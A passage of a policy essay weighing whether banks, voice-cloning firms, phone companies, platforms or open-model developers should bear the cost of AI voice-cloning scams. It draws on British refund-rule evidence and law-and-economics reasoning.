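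Besides efficiency, Calabresi and Melamed consider the distribution of wealth and other reasons of justice. Public Citizen's *Should banks bear the burden of Zelle scams?* argues that it is fair to ask banks to help stop scams because they get public benefits such as federal deposit insurance. The article concedes that new duties might discourage banks from accepting Zelle payments, but predicts that they will keep accepting payments into long-established accounts. That would be harder on people with new accounts. Some people in the British industry similarly worry that payment firms will stop serving customers who seem risky.

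### Should cloning companies pay?

Consumer groups say that voice-cloning companies should be held responsible for the fraud their tools make easy. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America (2026) said companies "cannot continue releasing powerful AI tools without meaningful safeguards" and then deny responsibility. He accused Speechify of failing to prevent "foreseeable harm".

The harm is foreseeable, and the company that makes the voice clone can check consent more cheaply than anyone else. But to make that company refund a victim, somebody would have to show that its tool produced the voice on a call that nobody recorded. Victims could almost never prove this, so a liability rule would give companies little reason to change.

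A duty to run a proper check avoids this problem, because a regulator can test the product without finding a victim. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, a law firm commentary, describes a related theory that the FTC tried against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. The agency alleged that Rytr broke the law by supplying a tool that customers could use to write fake reviews. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, so companies now have less to fear from that theory.

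The theory was also very broad, since almost any speech generator could help someone deceive. The "know or have reason to know" test that Consumer Reports supports is narrower. It would not cover a dubbing tool with a working consent check, but it would cover one that copies any voice when a user merely claims to have permission.

Some companies could benefit from such a duty. ElevenLabs already pays for several safeguards, as Biometric Update reports, so it has a commercial interest in a law that makes its competitors pay too.

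### Should phone companies and platforms pay?

UK Finance, which represents banks, complains that "only the banking sector reimburses victims" and says that online and telecoms companies "need to take much greater responsibility". Its annual report found that two-thirds of APP scams begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026).

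But scams that begin with a call or text account for just as much of the money lost, and they matter more for impersonation of relatives and banks. The banks' argument therefore applies to phone companies more strongly here than the usual emphasis on social media suggests.

Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) partly agrees, saying that everyone should play a part, "including tech firms and telcos". Its head, David Geale, accepted that where a scam's origin can be identified, "you want some incentives in that area to act", according to Retail Banker International, a trade magazine that favours making platforms pay. The magazine also asks how anyone would reliably trace where a fraud began.

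The EU's new rules avoid this problem for advertisements because a platform can be liable only after someone has reported the content. A phone call is over before anyone can report it, so any duty on phone companies must cover things they can check beforehand, such as whether a customer may use the displayed number or whether a foreign call is showing a domestic one.

Opponents think sharing liability would backfire. *Tackling scams requires a team effort*, from the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, warns of an "unedifying 'blame game'" between banks, phone companies and platforms, and says shared liability would weaken education campaigns and make scams more lucrative. It favours industry codes of conduct under online safety law. *Shared Liability*, from the think tank ECIPE, objects that the European Parliament's proposal moves responsibility beyond the payments industry to online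 platforms, which neither Britain nor Singapore did.

Disputes over who is at fault are a real danger if the victim has to wait for the outcome. The British rule avoids this by making the victim's bank pay first, so a dispute could take months without delaying the refund. The claim that scams would become more lucrative is weaker, because it assumes that refunds make people careless. There is little sign of this in the British evidence, though that evidence is thin.

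Firms outside Britain's voluntary refund code refunded far less than its members did. Codes of conduct work only for the companies that sign them, and the worst offenders have the least reason to sign.

### Should open-model developers pay?

Supporters of open models argue that openness improves safety. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), whose signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accepts that criminals can abuse open models but holds that "public access and scrutiny makes technology safer". Researchers use open voice models to build and test detectors, and a patient losing the ability to speak can run one at home without sending recordings to a company.

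The statement is about AI in general, and its argument applies less well to voice cloning. Scrutiny helps when people can find and fix a flaw, but here the model is working as designed.

Making developers liable for every later misuse would still be a poor rule. Once a developer has released a model, it can't prevent misuse, so it is no longer the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Capable models are already in circulation, and the Joint Economic Committee cites researchers who found that real-time cloning is within reach of people with "limited technical and financial means". The rule would burden careful developers of future models while criminals used the existing ones.

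Before release, a developer can take inexpensive precautions, such as building in a watermark that takes some effort to remove. After release, whoever runs the model on a public website can prevent misuse at the lowest cost, because they see every request. The operator of such a site should have the same duty to check consent as ElevenLabs.

### Who ends up paying

The company that pays a refund may not bear the cost in the end. Frontier Economics estimated that British consumers gained £73 million a year, £39 million in higher refunds and £34 million in avoided losses. If payment firms passed on all their extra spending on prevention and paperwork, each British adult would pay about £1 a year.

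This works like compulsory insurance, in which everyone pays a little so that a few people don't lose their savings. It is a good bargain for older people, who have more to lose, and most customers would not notice the charge.

Refund costs rose by 2.6% of revenue at one firm, while most firms' costs fell or rose by less than 0.5%. Smaller firms find cost increases harder to absorb, and a rule that drove them out of the market would leave customers with less choice. But the firms with the largest increases may be those that previously let their customers or other banks bear the loss, in which case the rule is working as intended.

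Liability has also created demand for fraud prevention. Twelve of the 23 firms that supplied data use outside companies to help detect fraud, and the founder of one such company said that pitches to investors now cite the British refund rule. A duty on phone companies could do the same for call blocking, which has no comparable source of demand.

### What a refund can't repair

A refund replaces money at its face value. Calabresi and Melamed would call this a liability rule, under which someone can take what is yours as long as the law makes them or someone else pay a price you didn't set. Under what they call a property rule, nobody may take it without your consent. A consent check enforces a property rule over a person's voice.

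Monetary figures leave out much of the harm. UK Finance acknowledges that a refund doesn't end the psychological harm, and Frontier Economics lists shame, distress and self-doubt among the effects that last beyond it. Frontier calculates that the fall in British scams means about 29,600 fewer people a year suffer lasting emotional harm.

The comparison formula includes none of this, which favours payment measures. If a clerk had refused the first transfer in Martinez, Del Mastro would have kept her $2,000 but still believed that a cartel had her daughter. The loss figures also exclude people who hear a cloned voice and never pay, some of whom spend an hour in terror.

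By a rough calculation, the fear these calls cause could cost twice as much as the money lost. At about $5,400 each, $22 million in losses implies some 4,000 paying victims a year. If the calls also frighten ten people for each one who pays, and sparing anyone the experience is worth $1,000, then the fear costs $44 million a year, counting the victims who pay as well. A model-level safeguard that stopped half of these calls would be worth $33 million a year, compared with $11 million if only the money is counted. Both assumptions are guesses, and $33 million is still well below what a payment measure might save on other scams.

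Some of that benefit would disappear if scammers went back to using actors, who can frighten a parent just as badly. Blocking the call prevents the fear whether the voice is cloned or acted, so unrepaired harm is a stronger argument for duties on phone companies than for duties on cloning companies. Blocking calls also protects people's trust in genuine ones. A grandmother who has been fooled once may stop answering the phone, and a refund won't help the grandson who needs to reach her.
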